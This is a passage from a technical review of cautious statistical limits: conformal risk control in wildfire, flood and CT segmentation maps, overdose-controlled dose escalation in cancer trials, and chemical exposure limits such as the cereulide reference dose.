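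For the U-Net, 94.9% of the map became "monitor" and 5.1% "evacuate". Dayan reports 100% coverage for this version, which is again trivial because every pixel belongs to one of the two flagged zones. The evacuation zone lies entirely within the 14.9% of the map that the same model flagged under the ordinary rule, so it cannot contain more of the fire than that area did. Dayan suggests setting the two boundaries separately, one from fire pixels and the other from non-fire pixels.

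### Radar maps of floods in new places

Nisfer and colleagues tested the method under harder conditions, with a 10% limit. The network compares radar images taken by the Sentinel-1 satellites before and after a flood. Radar works at night and through cloud. The data contain 403 labelled scenes from ten flood events in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas. The labels include permanent water, so the limit applies to rivers and lakes as well as newly flooded land.

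For each event in turn, Nisfer and colleagues trained the network on the other events, set the threshold with 66 to 78 calibration scenes from those events, and mapped the event they had left out. A relief agency would face the same situation when a flood strikes a region for which it has no labels.

Eight of the ten thresholds fell to zero, so those eight maps flagged every pixel. The area they flagged beyond the true water area ranged from 3 times the water area on the Mekong to 21 times in the United States. For Somalia and Nigeria, the threshold was 1/512, the lowest value above zero that the researchers allowed. Those two maps exceeded the 10% limit, with average miss rates of 17% and 20%, and still flagged about five times as much area as the water covered. Nigeria has only four scenes, so its figure is very uncertain.

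The network was reasonably accurate in some places. The usual measure of accuracy is the area that both the map and the labels mark as water, divided by the area that either marks. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to zero reduced this ratio from 0.86 to 0.24 for the Mekong and from 0.55 to 0.05 for the United States.

A shift between places cannot explain the zero thresholds, because Nisfer and colleagues chose each threshold before they used any data from the new event. Even at a threshold of 1/512, the average miss rate on the calibration scenes was too high. With 70 scenes, the rule allows the equivalent of 6.1 scenes missed entirely. If the network gave nearly all the water in seven scenes a probability below 0.2%, those scenes alone would push the threshold to zero.

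In Somalia and Nigeria, a threshold that met the limit on other events did not meet it on the new one. Shift between places may explain these failures, because it breaks exchangeability, as drift over time does on a single river.

**Recalibrating with local scenes.** In principle, labels from the new event should fix this. Nisfer and colleagues kept the network unchanged and reset only the threshold, using 10, 20 or 50 scenes from the new event and testing on the rest. They repeated this with 30 different draws of scenes for each event and each number of scenes.

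| Local scenes | Events | Draws | Met the 10% limit | Threshold above zero | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 210 | 199 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 5 | 150 | 148 | 14 | 12 |
| 50 | 3 | 90 | 84 | 30 | 24 |

Nearly all the draws met the limit, but most did so by flagging everything. All 11 failures with 10 scenes were in Ghana, where some scenes had no valid pixels, leaving fewer than nine usable scenes.

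Few events have enough scenes for the larger numbers, so the rows cover different events, and the fairest comparison is within one event. In Paraguay, the number of draws out of 30 that met both conditions rose from 2 with 10 scenes to 12 with 20 scenes and 24 with 50. In India and the United States, no draw gave a threshold above zero, even with 50 scenes. In additional runs with 20 scenes, 11 of 30 draws succeeded on the Mekong and 12 of 30 in Spain. The draws reuse the same scenes, so they are not independent.

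Even in the best case, with 50 local scenes in Paraguay, the median map flagged 26% of the area, whereas the labels mark about 8% of the event as water. Six of the 30 draws exceeded the 10% limit, which can happen because the limit holds only on average and each test used at most 15 scenes.

Labelling more scenes raises the allowed average miss rate from 0.010 towards 0.10, but never above 0.10. If the network gives almost no probability to more than 10% of the water in an average scene, the threshold will stay at or near zero however many scenes people label, so the network has to improve.

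Another option is to make no prediction where the input looks unfamiliar. Li, Matgen and Chini (2026), in *Quantifying and Communicating Uncertainty in SAR-Based Flood Mapping via Density-Aware Neural Networks*, did this for radar images of several kinds of flood, including flooded buildings and vegetation. The maps still missed 28.5% of the water on average, down from 36.9%, and planners have to treat the areas without a prediction as possibly flooded.

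### What could explain the contrast

The fire maps nearly met a strict limit and marked 85% of the land as safe with the two better models, whereas most of the flood maps marked no land as safe. The studies differ in several ways besides the hazard.

| | Dayan | Nisfer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Random share of the same data | Flood events left out of training and calibration |
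| What the miss rate averages over | Pooled pixels | Scenes, each with equal weight |
| Calibration set | 2,781 images | 66 to 78 scenes |
| Limit on the miss rate | 5% | 10% |
| Lowest threshold above zero | No fixed minimum | 1/512 |

The random split of individual examples makes the wildfire test easier, because a model can train on one day of a fire and be tested on the next. *Next Day Wildfire Spread* instead assigned whole weeks to training or testing and left a one-day gap between weeks, which keeps most consecutive days of a fire together. The easier test could help explain why the wildfire thresholds worked on the test data and those for Somalia and Nigeria did not. It cannot explain the eight zeros, since the network had trained on other scenes from the same events as the calibration scenes.

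The choice between pooling pixels and weighting scenes equally could matter more for the zeros. With equal weights, missing a pond that is the only water in its scene counts as much as missing a flooded valley. If the flood network failed mainly on scenes with little water, pooling the pixels would have given higher thresholds. In Somalia, however, the choice made little difference. The miss rate was 16.9% for pooled pixels and 17.3% for equally weighted scenes.

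The size of the calibration set probably matters little in itself. With 66 scenes, the allowed average miss rate is 8.6%, close to the 10% limit. The size of the training set may matter more. Dayan trained on 12,981 images, while Nisfer and colleagues trained on about 270 to 320 larger scenes. A network trained on fewer places may assign a probability near zero to more of the water in its calibration scenes.

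The lowest nonzero threshold that Nisfer and colleagues allowed, 1/512, could also matter. It is about 0.002, roughly the threshold that Dayan's U-Net needed. With the same list of allowed thresholds, the U-Net would have received 1/512, and a slightly worse model would have received zero and flagged everything. Thresholds between zero and 1/512 might also have given useful flood maps, but Nisfer and colleagues did not test any.

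Neither study varies these features one at a time, so their effects are unknown. Calibrating the wildfire models image by image would isolate the effect of pooling. To test the effect of new places, researchers could use *DailyWildfireCAN* (2026), a dataset of Canadian wildfires from 2017 to 2024 with three test sets. One has fires from the training regions in a new year, another has fires from new regions in the training years, and the hardest has fires from new regions in the new year. The training data excludes fires within 50 km of the held-out regions.

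Work on CT scans better isolates the effect of a new place. In *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026) set a separate threshold for each of 12 organs, with a 10% limit on the average share of the organ missed. The thresholds met the limit on held-out scans from the original collection, but seven of the 12 organs exceeded it on scans from another collection. The miss rate for the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, rose from 6% to 30%. Two of the five organs that stayed within the limit, the adrenal glands, had thresholds of zero.

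The transferred thresholds appeared safer with fewer calibration scans. With 59 scans instead of more than 200, typically only two organs exceeded the limit, because the smaller sample required a larger correction, which lowered the thresholds and enlarged the marked areas. The number of exceeded limits can therefore fall even when the maps get worse.

Local recalibration worked much better here than for floods. With 10 to 15 scans from the new collection, predictions for six organs met the limit, and at least half of the volume they marked belonged to the organ. Predictions for four other organs did not meet both conditions, even with 100 scans. As with Paraguay and India, a few local labels were enough only where the model already separated the target well from its surroundings.

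Adhikary and colleagues found that, with 25 local scans, conformal risk control kept the average miss within the limit. For the worst organ, however, the miss exceeded 10% in 17.4% of cases and was nearly total in some. A stricter rule requires the long-run average miss to be within the limit for at least 90% of possible calibration sets. With the same scans, the worst organ's figure under this rule was 1.0%. For a 10% limit, the stricter rule needs at least 22 or 23 scans, while conformal risk control needs at least nine.

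### Smaller maps under the same limit

In the usual procedure, training finishes before anyone chooses the threshold, so the model never learns to do well at the threshold it will end up with. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, include the threshold rule in the training itself:

1. Split each small batch of training images into two halves.
2. Apply the risk-control rule to one half to find the threshold.
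3. Measure the false alarms at that threshold on the other half.
4. Adjust the model to reduce those false alarms, taking into account that changing the model also moves the threshold.
5. After training, set the final threshold with fresh calibration images.

The fourth step is possible because the threshold always equals the probability the model assigns to one particular pixel. Calculating how a change in the model affects that probability is therefore enough to show how the threshold moves.

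They tested this on images of polyps, small growths in the bowel, limiting the miss rate to 1%, 5% or 10%. Under the 1% limit, ordinary methods flagged up to 80% of healthy pixels. Training through the risk-control step reduced the false alarm rate by 23% to 42% on average, and the miss rate stayed within its limit.

Another approach lets the threshold vary from image to image. A single threshold has to be low enough for the hard images, so it flags too much on the easy ones. Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control*, train a second network to predict the highest threshold that would meet the limit on each image. They then use calibration images to fit a formula that sets the threshold from the features this network has learned.

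This raised precision, the share of flagged pixels that are correct, from 0.395 to 0.457 on polyp images and from 0.363 to 0.403 on fire images. Both versions caught about 90% of the target area. For the same number of correct pixels, the flagged area is roughly 14% smaller for polyps and 10% smaller for fires. That reduction would help with an evacuation zone, but it would be too small to make a map that flags everything useful.

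Adapting the threshold to each image can also spread the misses more evenly. In *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation*, Luo and Zhou (2025) found that a single threshold for all images caught 90% of polyp pixels on average, as intended, but the share caught had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points between images. They instead flag the smallest set of pixels that holds a given share of each image's total predicted probability. They also correct the probabilities and calibrate separately for images with small and large predicted polyps.

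With all three changes, the average gap between the share caught in an image and the 90% target fell from 15.7 to 10.1 percentage points. This measure counts catching too much the same as catching too little, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from reducing the dangerous shortfalls.

A planner who worries mainly about the worst scenes can limit those directly. Yeh and colleagues extend the rule to conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among the worst share of cases. They replace each loss L with

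t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − δ)

and apply the usual rule to the result. Here δ is 0.9 for the worst tenth of cases, and t is a number chosen in advance without using the calibration set. They tested this version on the financial losses of a battery operator, not on maps.

For a map, keeping the average miss rate in the worst tenth of scenes below 10% would take at least 99 labelled scenes instead of nine. This is because, with t = 0 and δ = 0.9, the formula multiplies every miss rate by ten, including the 1 that the rule adds for the new scene. No other choice of t reduces the 99-scene minimum.

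## Cancer dose trials that limit the chance of overdose

Doctors first test a cancer drug in people to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate. The patients usually have advanced cancer and no standard treatments left. Doctors give a small group a low dose, wait one treatment cycle (usually three to six weeks) for severe side effects, and then choose the dose for the next group. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) defines the maximum tolerated dose as the one at which a chosen share of patients would have a medically unacceptable side effect. Researchers often set this share between 20% and 33%, or lower if the side effects could be fatal. Doctors accept this risk because they expect higher doses to work better against the tumour.

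Nobody knows the tolerated dose in advance, and the dangerous error is to overestimate it. A cautious estimate is therefore a low quantile, rather than the high quantile one would choose for a landslide or a flood.

The traditional method, the 3+3 rule, makes no estimate of the tolerated dose. Three patients get a dose, and if none has a severe side effect, the next three get the next dose up. If one does, three more get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of those three has one. In all other cases escalation stops, and doctors take the dose below as the tolerated one. Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics*, give the chance of moving up from a dose where each patient has a probability p of a severe side effect, with q = 1 − p:

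q³ + 3pq⁵

The trial moves up to a higher dose 71% of the time when the current dose seriously harms 20% of patients, 43% of the time when it seriously harms 33%, and 17% of the time when it seriously harms 50%.

### One rule, read as a quantile or as a loss

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, proposed limiting the chance of overdose directly. Their method, escalation with overdose control (EWOC), works as follows:

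1. Before the trial, choose a probability distribution for the tolerated dose (the prior) and a curve linking dose to the risk of severe side effects.
2. After each patient or group, update the distribution with the new results.
3. Give the next group the dose whose probability of exceeding the tolerated dose is α, often 0.25.

A dose is too high when it exceeds the tolerated dose, so the dose in step 3 is the α-quantile of the updated distribution.

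The same dose also minimises the pinball loss with τ = α, which weights each milligram of underdosing by α and each milligram of overdosing by 1 − α. A milligram of overdosing therefore counts (1 − α)/α times as much as a milligram of underdosing, or three times as much when α is 0.25. Tighiouart and Rogatko suggest that doctors could use this ratio to choose α. Three to one is a low ratio for a hazard that can kill, but underdosing also harms patients with advanced cancer.

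The limit α is separate from the target rate of side effects. If the target is 33%, a third of patients will have severe side effects even when they all get exactly the tolerated dose.

Suppose the current distribution for the tolerated dose is normal, with a mean of 100 mg and a standard deviation of 20 mg. The 25% quantile lies 0.674 standard deviations below the mean, at 86.5 mg. If the drug comes in doses of 60, 80 and 100 mg, the group gets 80 mg, which has a 16% chance of being too high. The main rival method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher introduced in *Continual reassessment method* (1990), targets the best estimate, so it would give 100 mg, which has a 50% chance of being too high.

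*Comparison between continuous and discrete doses using Escalation With Overdose Control* (2017) describes two ways to handle fixed dose levels. Rounding down prioritizes safety, while rounding to the nearest level allows freer exploration of the doses. Both methods give 80 mg here. But if the standard deviation were 12 mg, the quantile would be 91.9 mg and the nearest level would be 100 mg, so rounding up to it would raise the chance of overdose from 25% to 50%.

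To see how the updating works, suppose the target rate is a third and every extra 20 mg doubles the odds of a severe side effect. The risk at 80 mg is then 50% if the tolerated dose is 60 mg, 33% if it is 80 mg and 20% if it is 100 mg. Starting from the same normal distribution and rounding down, the results at 80 mg lead to these decisions:

| Severe side effects at 80 mg | Chance that 80 mg is too high | Chance that 100 mg is too high | Next dose |
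|---|---|---|---|
| No patients treated yet | 16% | 50% | 80 mg |
| None in 3 patients | 6% | 34% | 80 mg |
| 1 in 3 patients | 18% | 59% | 80 mg |
| 2 in 3 patients | 39% | 80% | 60 mg |
| None in 6 patients | 3% | 23% | 100 mg |

After three patients without severe side effects, doctors following the 3+3 rule would raise the dose to 100 mg. Under EWOC, the doctors first treat three more patients at 80 mg.

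### What the limit depends on

The accuracy of the percentages in the table depends on the prior. Tighiouart and Rogatko warn that if the prior is flat and the true tolerated dose is close to the starting dose, it takes many patients for the estimate to settle near the true dose.

*Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Bartroff and Lai, 2011) compares the continual reassessment method with a version of EWOC in which α rises during the trial. Bartroff and Lai simulated trials of 24 patients for a colon cancer drug, with doses from 140 to 425 mg per square metre of body surface and a target rate of a third. Their prior treated the maximum tolerated dose as equally likely to lie anywhere in that range.

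| True tolerated dose (mg/m²) | Overdosed, EWOC | Overdosed, continual reassessment |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the prior | 37% | 56% |
| 404 | 0% | 2% |
| 269 | 33% | 83% |
| 227 | 73% | 94% |

*GUIP1*, which describes software for these trials, states that EWOC guarantees that the expected share of patients overdosed is at most α. This guarantee holds on average over the doses possible under the prior, much as conformal coverage holds on average over slopes. If the drug is more toxic than expected, most patients may receive too high a dose.

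Overdosing did little harm in the last row, however. About 34% of the EWOC patients had severe side effects, barely above the target, because the risk was already 30% at the lowest dose and rose slowly with dose. Bartroff and Lai also tried a loss based on the excess risk of side effects instead of the excess dose. With tolerated doses drawn from the prior, this loss cut overdosing to 17.5%, but its final estimate of the tolerated dose averaged 50 mg/m² too low.

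The assumed dose-toxicity curve can also be wrong. The Bayesian logistic regression model has become the predominant model in recent dose-finding work, according to *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose-Finding Trials*, and trials often combine it with an EWOC-style limit. In a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib, described in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, doctors gave the largest dose with less than a 25% chance of carrying too high a risk. *A Novel Method for Inserting Dose Levels Mid-Trial* shows that this model can miss a sharp rise in toxicity. In its two-drug example, none of 12 patients had a toxic response at the lowest combination, but 9 of 12 did when one drug was raised a level, and 8 of 12 did when the other was raised instead. The model greatly overestimated the risk at the lowest combination and underestimated it at the two higher ones, an error that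 can lead to overdoses.

Patients also differ, so a trial's overall rate of side effects can look safe even when the rate in one group is too high. Tighiouart and Rogatko describe a trial with a target rate of 20% in which 6 of 39 patients (15%) had severe side effects. Four of the six were among the 11 patients with kidney cancer, a rate of 36%, while the other 28 patients mostly got doses that were too low. Tighiouart and Rogatko recommend adjusting doses for traits such as cancer type, and argue from their simulations that adjusting for a trait that turns out not to matter does little harm. *On Inclusion of Covariates in Model Based Dose Finding Clinical Trial Designs*, from 2025, found more harm. When no trait mattered, including traits in the model raised overdosing among later patients from 15% to 22% and cut the share given the right dose from 71% to about 55%. Methods that could discount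 irrelevant traits kept overdosing to 17% or 18%.

### How the designs compare

Interval designs don't use a dose-toxicity curve. In the best known, BOIN (Bayesian optimal interval design), doctors compare the observed rate of severe side effects at the current dose with two boundaries fixed before the trial. *A model-assisted design for phase I oncology drug combination trials incorporating backfill* (2026) uses boundaries of 23.6% and 35.8%. The dose goes up if the observed rate is below the lower boundary, goes down if it is above the upper one, and otherwise stays the same. With three patients, the dose goes up if none has severe side effects, stays the same if one does, and goes down if two or three do.

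Ananthakrishnan and colleagues simulated 11 designs with a target rate of about 20%. The figures below average their results over three dose-toxicity curves.

| Design | Trials that found the right dose | Patients overdosed | Patients underdosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 52% | 22% | 50% |
| BOIN | 57% | 12% | 52% |
| Continual reassessment | 68% | 13% | 46% |
| EWOC | 56% | 26% | 29% |

Of these four methods, EWOC overdosed the most patients, although it is designed to prevent overdosing. On the curve with the gentlest rise in toxicity, it recommended too high a dose in 51% of trials. The settings may explain this, since the EWOC software allows α to rise during the trial, and the continual reassessment method in this comparison was more cautious than the original because it typically chose a dose below its estimate.

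Mozgunov and Jaki (2019), in *Improving safety of the continual reassessment method via a modified allocation rule*, found the opposite with α fixed at 0.25. Across ten scenarios with 40 patients and six doses, EWOC led to about two fewer severe side effects per trial than the continual reassessment method, but it selected the right dose in about 52% of trials, compared with 72% for the continual reassessment method.

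They also tested a different asymmetric loss. With p for the estimated risk at a dose, γ for the target rate and a for a number that sets the asymmetry, it is

(p − γ)² / (p^a × (1 − p)^(2 − a))

If the target risk is 30% and two doses have estimated risks of 20% and 40%, squared error rates them equally. With a = 0.5, the new loss is lower for the safer dose. With a = 0.1, the method led to about as few severe side effects as EWOC and found the right dose in about 68% of trials. This suggests that protecting patients need not make the final estimate so much worse. However, the method also used a simpler dose-toxicity model than EWOC, so the new loss may not explain all of the improvement.

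These comparisons come from simulations. In its review of BOIN, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the design generally did well but cautioned that such findings depend on the models and parameters used to build the scenarios. In practice, EWOC was rarely used for a long time. *Toxicity-dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) cites a review of 1,235 cancer trials published between 1991 and 2006, only three of which used EWOC.

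### Doses too low to help

The main criticism of cautious designs is that they give many patients doses too weak to work. *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials* (Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu, 2009) describes the guiding principle of dose escalation as avoiding giving too many patients such doses while preserving safety. Real trials have fallen well short of this. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues cite a review of 41 trials run with the 3+3 rule, in which about 45% of patients were underdosed and 20% overdosed. *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration* cites a review of 460 early cancer trials in which 10.6% of the patients assessed responded to treatment. Some of the drugs may not have worked at any dose, so low doses cannot fully explain this response rate.

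Wheeler and colleagues tested the criticism on EWOC itself. In their simulations with six fixed doses, a constant α of 0.25 led to the fewest overdoses, but it put the fewest patients on the right dose in eight of the ten scenarios. It put the most patients on the right dose in the other two, where the lowest dose was the right one.

The usual reply is to start with a low α and raise it to 0.5 as results come in. The dose then moves from a low quantile to the median, and overdosing, which at first counts three times as much as underdosing, ends up counting the same. Tighiouart and Rogatko argue that a low α matters most at the start, when a dose could be far above the tolerated one.

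Even with α fixed at 25%, dosing becomes less cautious as the distribution narrows, because the 25% quantile moves closer to the median. It is 13.5 mg below the median when the standard deviation is 20 mg and 3.4 mg below when the standard deviation is 5 mg. The argument for raising α is stronger when a trial can give only fixed dose levels. If the tolerated dose is exactly 100 mg and the distribution narrows around it, the 25% quantile stays just below 100 mg. A trial that rounds down to the nearest level would keep giving 80 mg however many patients it treated.

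The distribution of the tolerated dose may still be wide when α reaches 0.5. In one of Tighiouart and Rogatko's trials, α rose from 0.3 to 0.5. After 33 patients, the next dose was 328 mg/m², but the 95% interval for the tolerated dose still ran from about 160 to 536 mg/m².

Raising α on a fixed schedule can also increase the dose right after a patient has had a severe side effect. This was rare in Wheeler and colleagues' simulations, but when it happened with fixed dose levels, the dose rose by 50 mg/m². They solve this by raising α only after a patient has had no severe side effect. For a trial of 40 patients with a target rate of a third and a starting α of 0.25, each such patient after the first raises α by about 0.02, up to a maximum of 0.5.

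Keeping α low throughout creates a different problem at the end, when doctors must recommend a dose for later trials. If they use the median, they may recommend a dose much higher than any they have tested. In most of Wheeler and colleagues' scenarios, the median after a fixed-α trial was too high on average, while the dose the next patient would have received was too low.

**Limiting underdosing directly.** Other designs weigh the chance that the current dose is too low against the chance that it is too high. *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (2024) gives one such rule:

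(1 − α) × P(too low)/u > α × P(too high)/(1 − o)

Risks below u count as too low and risks above o as too high. The probability that the risk falls in each of these ranges is divided by the width of that range. Suppose u is 16%, o is 33% and both probabilities are 30%. With α = 0.25, the left side is 1.41 and the right side is 0.11, so the dose goes up. Yet the current dose already has a 30% chance of being too high, which is more than EWOC would allow with the same α.

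### Treating patients while learning from them

Each dose treats a patient and provides information for treating later ones. EWOC and the continual reassessment method choose the best dose for the next patient without accounting for how much researchers would learn from the result.

Bartroff and Lai also account for the next patient. For each possible dose, they calculate the expected loss for the current patient. They then work out how each possible result would change the distribution, and which dose the next patient would get. They multiply the next patient's expected loss by a weight λ, add it to the current patient's, and choose the dose with the lowest total. A larger λ puts more emphasis on learning.

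When tolerated doses were drawn from the prior, this version overdosed between 27% and 30% of patients, compared with 37% for EWOC with a rising α. With the larger λ, its final estimate was also slightly more accurate. Looking ahead therefore did not put patients in the trial at more risk, at least when the prior was right. However, in about 15% of steps the dose went up after a severe side effect or down after a patient had none, and doctors might refuse to follow such a recommendation.

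*Dose-finding design based on level set estimation* (2025) favours doses whose safety is most uncertain, but gives less weight to those that are probably too toxic. If p is the probability that a dose is safe, its score is

p^r × min(p, 1 − p)

and the next patient gets the dose with the highest score. Two doses that are safe with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 are equally uncertain, so with r = 0 they tie at 0.4. With r = 1 they score 0.24 and 0.16, and the safer one wins. A higher r is more cautious, but unlike α it does not set a maximum chance of overdose.

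### Dose optimisation and late side effects

The criticism that these trials underdose patients assumes that a higher dose works better. This is true of many older chemotherapy drugs, but the benefit of some newer targeted drugs may level off well below the maximum tolerated dose. If a lower dose of such a drug works equally well, giving it is not underdosing. In 2021 the FDA launched Project Optimus, which encourages companies to compare the benefit and safety of several doses before large trials begin.

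Backfilling is one way to gather the evidence. It gives extra patients doses that the trial has already cleared while escalation continues. *A model-assisted design for phase I oncology drug combination trials incorporating backfill* reports that the main benefit is more patients treated at or below the tolerated dose. Backfilling does not always help to find the tolerated dose, and in five scenarios the design without it did consistently better.

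Some side effects appear only after the observation period. Doctors who choose the next dose before then will think the drug is safer than it is, which is an error in the dangerous direction. A longer observation period would catch more of these side effects, but it delays treatment for new patients. Tighiouart and Rogatko note that patients who arrive during the wait usually get the current dose, so the pending results don't inform their treatment.

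Some designs count patients who are still being observed as partial observations. In the simplest version, a patient who is halfway through the observation period without a severe side effect counts as about half an observation. If most side effects come late in the period, this method underestimates the risk, and the estimated tolerated dose will be too high.

*BE-BOIN* (2026) combines backfilling with an allowance for late side effects. In simulations, it found the tolerated dose in 55% of trials, compared with 56% for a backfilling design without that allowance. In the first two scenarios, it overdosed about as many patients and finished about a quarter sooner. A version based on the continual reassessment method escalated doses more aggressively. When the highest dose was the right one, that version found it in 87% of trials, compared with 68% for BE-BOIN, but it overdosed 3.9 more patients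 per trial, averaged across the scenarios.

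## Exposure limits for chemicals

An exposure limit is the largest amount of a chemical that a regulator considers acceptable for people to take in through food, water or air. The dangerous error is to set it too high. Cancer doctors can raise a drug's dose in patients until side effects appear, but regulators often have only data from animal experiments. They take a dose that had a small effect on animals and divide it by safety factors.

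The starting dose used to be the no-observed-adverse-effect level, the highest tested dose at which the animals showed no clear harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) notes that this level has to be one of the doses in the study and that it does not account for how steeply the response rises with dose or for statistical uncertainty. Ignoring the uncertainty is dangerous when there are few animals. If a dose makes 45% of animals ill, all the animals in a group of five will stay well one time in 20, and the dose will look harmless.

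Regulators now prefer the benchmark dose, the dose that causes a small effect chosen in advance, such as illness in an extra 10% of animals. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Software* gives 1% to 10% as the usual range for this effect. Regulators start from the lower confidence bound on this dose, the BMDL, when they set the exposure limit. *A new Bayesian framework for dose response modelling and benchmark dose determination* (Aerts et al., 2026) calls the BMDL a "statistically defined conservative" starting point. Testing fewer animals widens the confidence interval and lowers the BMDL, so weaker data lead to a stricter exposure limit.

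### From shrews to infant formula

From December 2025, several European countries recalled infant formula that contained cereulide, a bacterial toxin that causes vomiting and, in rare cases, fatal liver failure. No legal limit existed, so the European Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for a safe dose. Eskes, Cortiñas-Abrahantes and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid risk assessment on acute reference dose (ARfD) of cereulide in infants*, based it on a 1995 experiment with 20 Asian house shrews:

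| Dose (µg per kg of body weight) | Shrews that vomited |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 | 1 of 5 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 |

They followed EFSA's 2022 guidance:

1. Fit eight dose-response curves to the data and average them, giving more weight to the curves that the data support better.
2. Find the benchmark dose for a 10% increase in vomiting. The best estimate was 10.4 µg/kg, with a 90% interval from 4.2 to 18.0.
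3. Take the lower end, 4.2 µg/kg, as the BMDL. If the model is right, the true benchmark dose has a 5% chance of being lower.
4. Divide by 10 because people may be more sensitive than shrews, by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, and by 3 because young infants break down and excrete chemicals less well than adults. This gives 4.2/300, or 0.014 µg/kg.
5. Divide by a high daily intake of formula, 260 mL per kg of body weight. Formula with more than 0.054 µg of cereulide per litre may then exceed the safe dose.

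The best estimate of 10.4 µg/kg is surprisingly high, since one shrew in five vomited at 8 µg/kg. One likely reason is that the experiment had no untreated shrews, so the model had to estimate how many would have vomited anyway. Its default assumption allowed for anything up to 81%. When Eskes and colleagues assumed a figure closer to zero, the BMDL fell from 4.2 to 3.08 µg/kg, which would have made the safe dose 0.010 µg/kg. They kept the BMDL of 4.2 µg/kg and called the difference minor compared with the cautious uncertainty factors. That is reasonable for one decision, but the factors are meant to cover differences between species and between people. If assessors also rely on them to cover other doubts, less of the margin is left for those differences.

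The Dutch public health institute had used the same experiment in 2013. It derived a lower BMDL, 3 µg/kg, but divided it by only 100, so its safe dose of 0.03 µg/kg was about twice EFSA's. The institute had not set that value specifically for young infants.

The US method is similar. *Development of an oral reference dose for the perfluorinated compound GenX* gives the EPA formula:

safe dose = human equivalent dose / (UF_A × UF_H × UF_S × UF_D)

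The human equivalent dose is the animal BMDL adjusted for body size. The four uncertainty factors cover remaining differences between species, differences between people, studies that were too short, and missing studies.

EFSA also adds factors for missing studies. Trifluoroacetic acid is a breakdown product of some refrigerants and pesticides. To derive its limit, Cavelier, Coja and colleagues (2026, *Scientific Report on consumer health‐based guidance values for trifluoroacetic acid*) divided a BMDL of 8.6 mg/kg a day by the usual 100, and then by 5 because there was no long-term cancer study and there were no tests on the developing immune system. The result is 0.017 mg/kg a day. EFSA's published limit is 0.014. Most of the studies used the acid's heavier sodium salt, and converting to the pure acid would account for the difference.

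The choice of statistical method can matter as much as the usual factor of 100. *Selection of the critical effect size alters hazard characterization* re-analysed an experiment on monkeys that received PFOS, a long-lasting industrial chemical. For a 5% change in HDL cholesterol, an older method gave a BMDL of 61 ng per mL of blood serum, and a Bayesian method gave 5,802 ng per mL, 95 times as high.

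### Predicting toxicity from structure

Many chemicals have no animal data. Canada's list of industrial chemicals alone includes more than 16,000 that computer models could assess from their molecular structure. These models often predict the LD50, the dose that kills half of the test animals. A lower LD50 means a more toxic chemical, so the dangerous error is predicting one that is too high.

In *Conservative consensus QSAR approach for the prediction of rat acute oral toxicity*, Achar, Firman and Cronin (2025) ran three free models on 6,229 compounds with known LD50s in rats. The models were TEST from the EPA, CATMoS from the US National Toxicology Program and VEGA from the Mario Negri Institute in Milan. Their "conservative consensus model" takes the lowest of the three predicted LD50s for each compound. They sorted the predictions into the six categories of the international labelling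 system, which run from "fatal if swallowed" to "not classified", and compared them with the experimental categories.

| Model | Predicted less toxic than it is | Predicted more toxic than it is | Under-predicted among the 208 most toxic | Rated harmful or worse among the 2,040 least toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEST | 20% | 24% | 143 | 843 |
| CATMoS | 10% | 25% | 82 | 510 |
| VEGA | 5% | 8% | 27 | 219 |
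| Consensus | 2% | 37% | 20 | 1,029 |

The consensus model rarely classified a dangerous compound as safe. Of the 1,044 compounds it placed in the two least toxic categories, only 33 belonged in a more toxic one, compared with 368 of 1,565 for TEST alone. The tradeoff was that the consensus model rated half of the least toxic compounds as harmful or worse.

The consensus model under-predicts only when all three models do. If their errors were independent, that would happen for about 0.1% of compounds (20% × 10% × 5%), or six, but it happened for 130. Some compounds are probably hard for every model to predict, and the models learned from overlapping data, so the three predictions give much less protection than three independent ones would.

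Its 2% under-prediction rate is also probably too low for new chemicals. When VEGA has a measured LD50 for a compound, it returns that value instead of a prediction, and it did so for 4,814 of the 6,229 compounds. If all 130 under-predictions were among the other 1,415, the rate for those would be 9%.

About three quarters of the compounds were also in the training data of TEST and CATMoS. Achar and colleagues argue that this overlap matters little, because both models over-predicted about as often for compounds they had not trained on as for those they had. But their figures imply that CATMoS under-predicted about 17% of the compounds outside its training set, compared with 7% of those inside it.

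The 2% under-prediction rate also resulted from the three models used, rather than from a target anyone set. Adding a fourth model could only lower that rate or leave it unchanged, while over-predictions could only increase or stay the same. A simpler method would be to divide the best single model's predictions by a fixed number, chosen so that it under-predicted equally rarely. Achar and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear whether taking the lowest prediction is an efficient way to be cautious.

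### Multiplying cautious steps

The cereulide limit combines a low estimate of the benchmark dose, three uncertainty factors and a high estimate of how much formula infants drink. When every step is cautious, the combined result is more cautious than any single step. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* calculates this effect for lognormal quantities, whose logarithms follow a bell curve.

If three independent lognormal factors have the same spread, with σ the standard deviation of each one's logarithm, then the 95% point of each factor lies 1.645σ above its median on the log scale. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the product of the three 95% points lies 3 × 1.645σ, or 4.93σ, above the median of the product. But the standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ, or 1.73σ, because independent factors are rarely all high at once. The product of the 95% points is therefore 4.93/1.73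 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, which is the 99.8% point.

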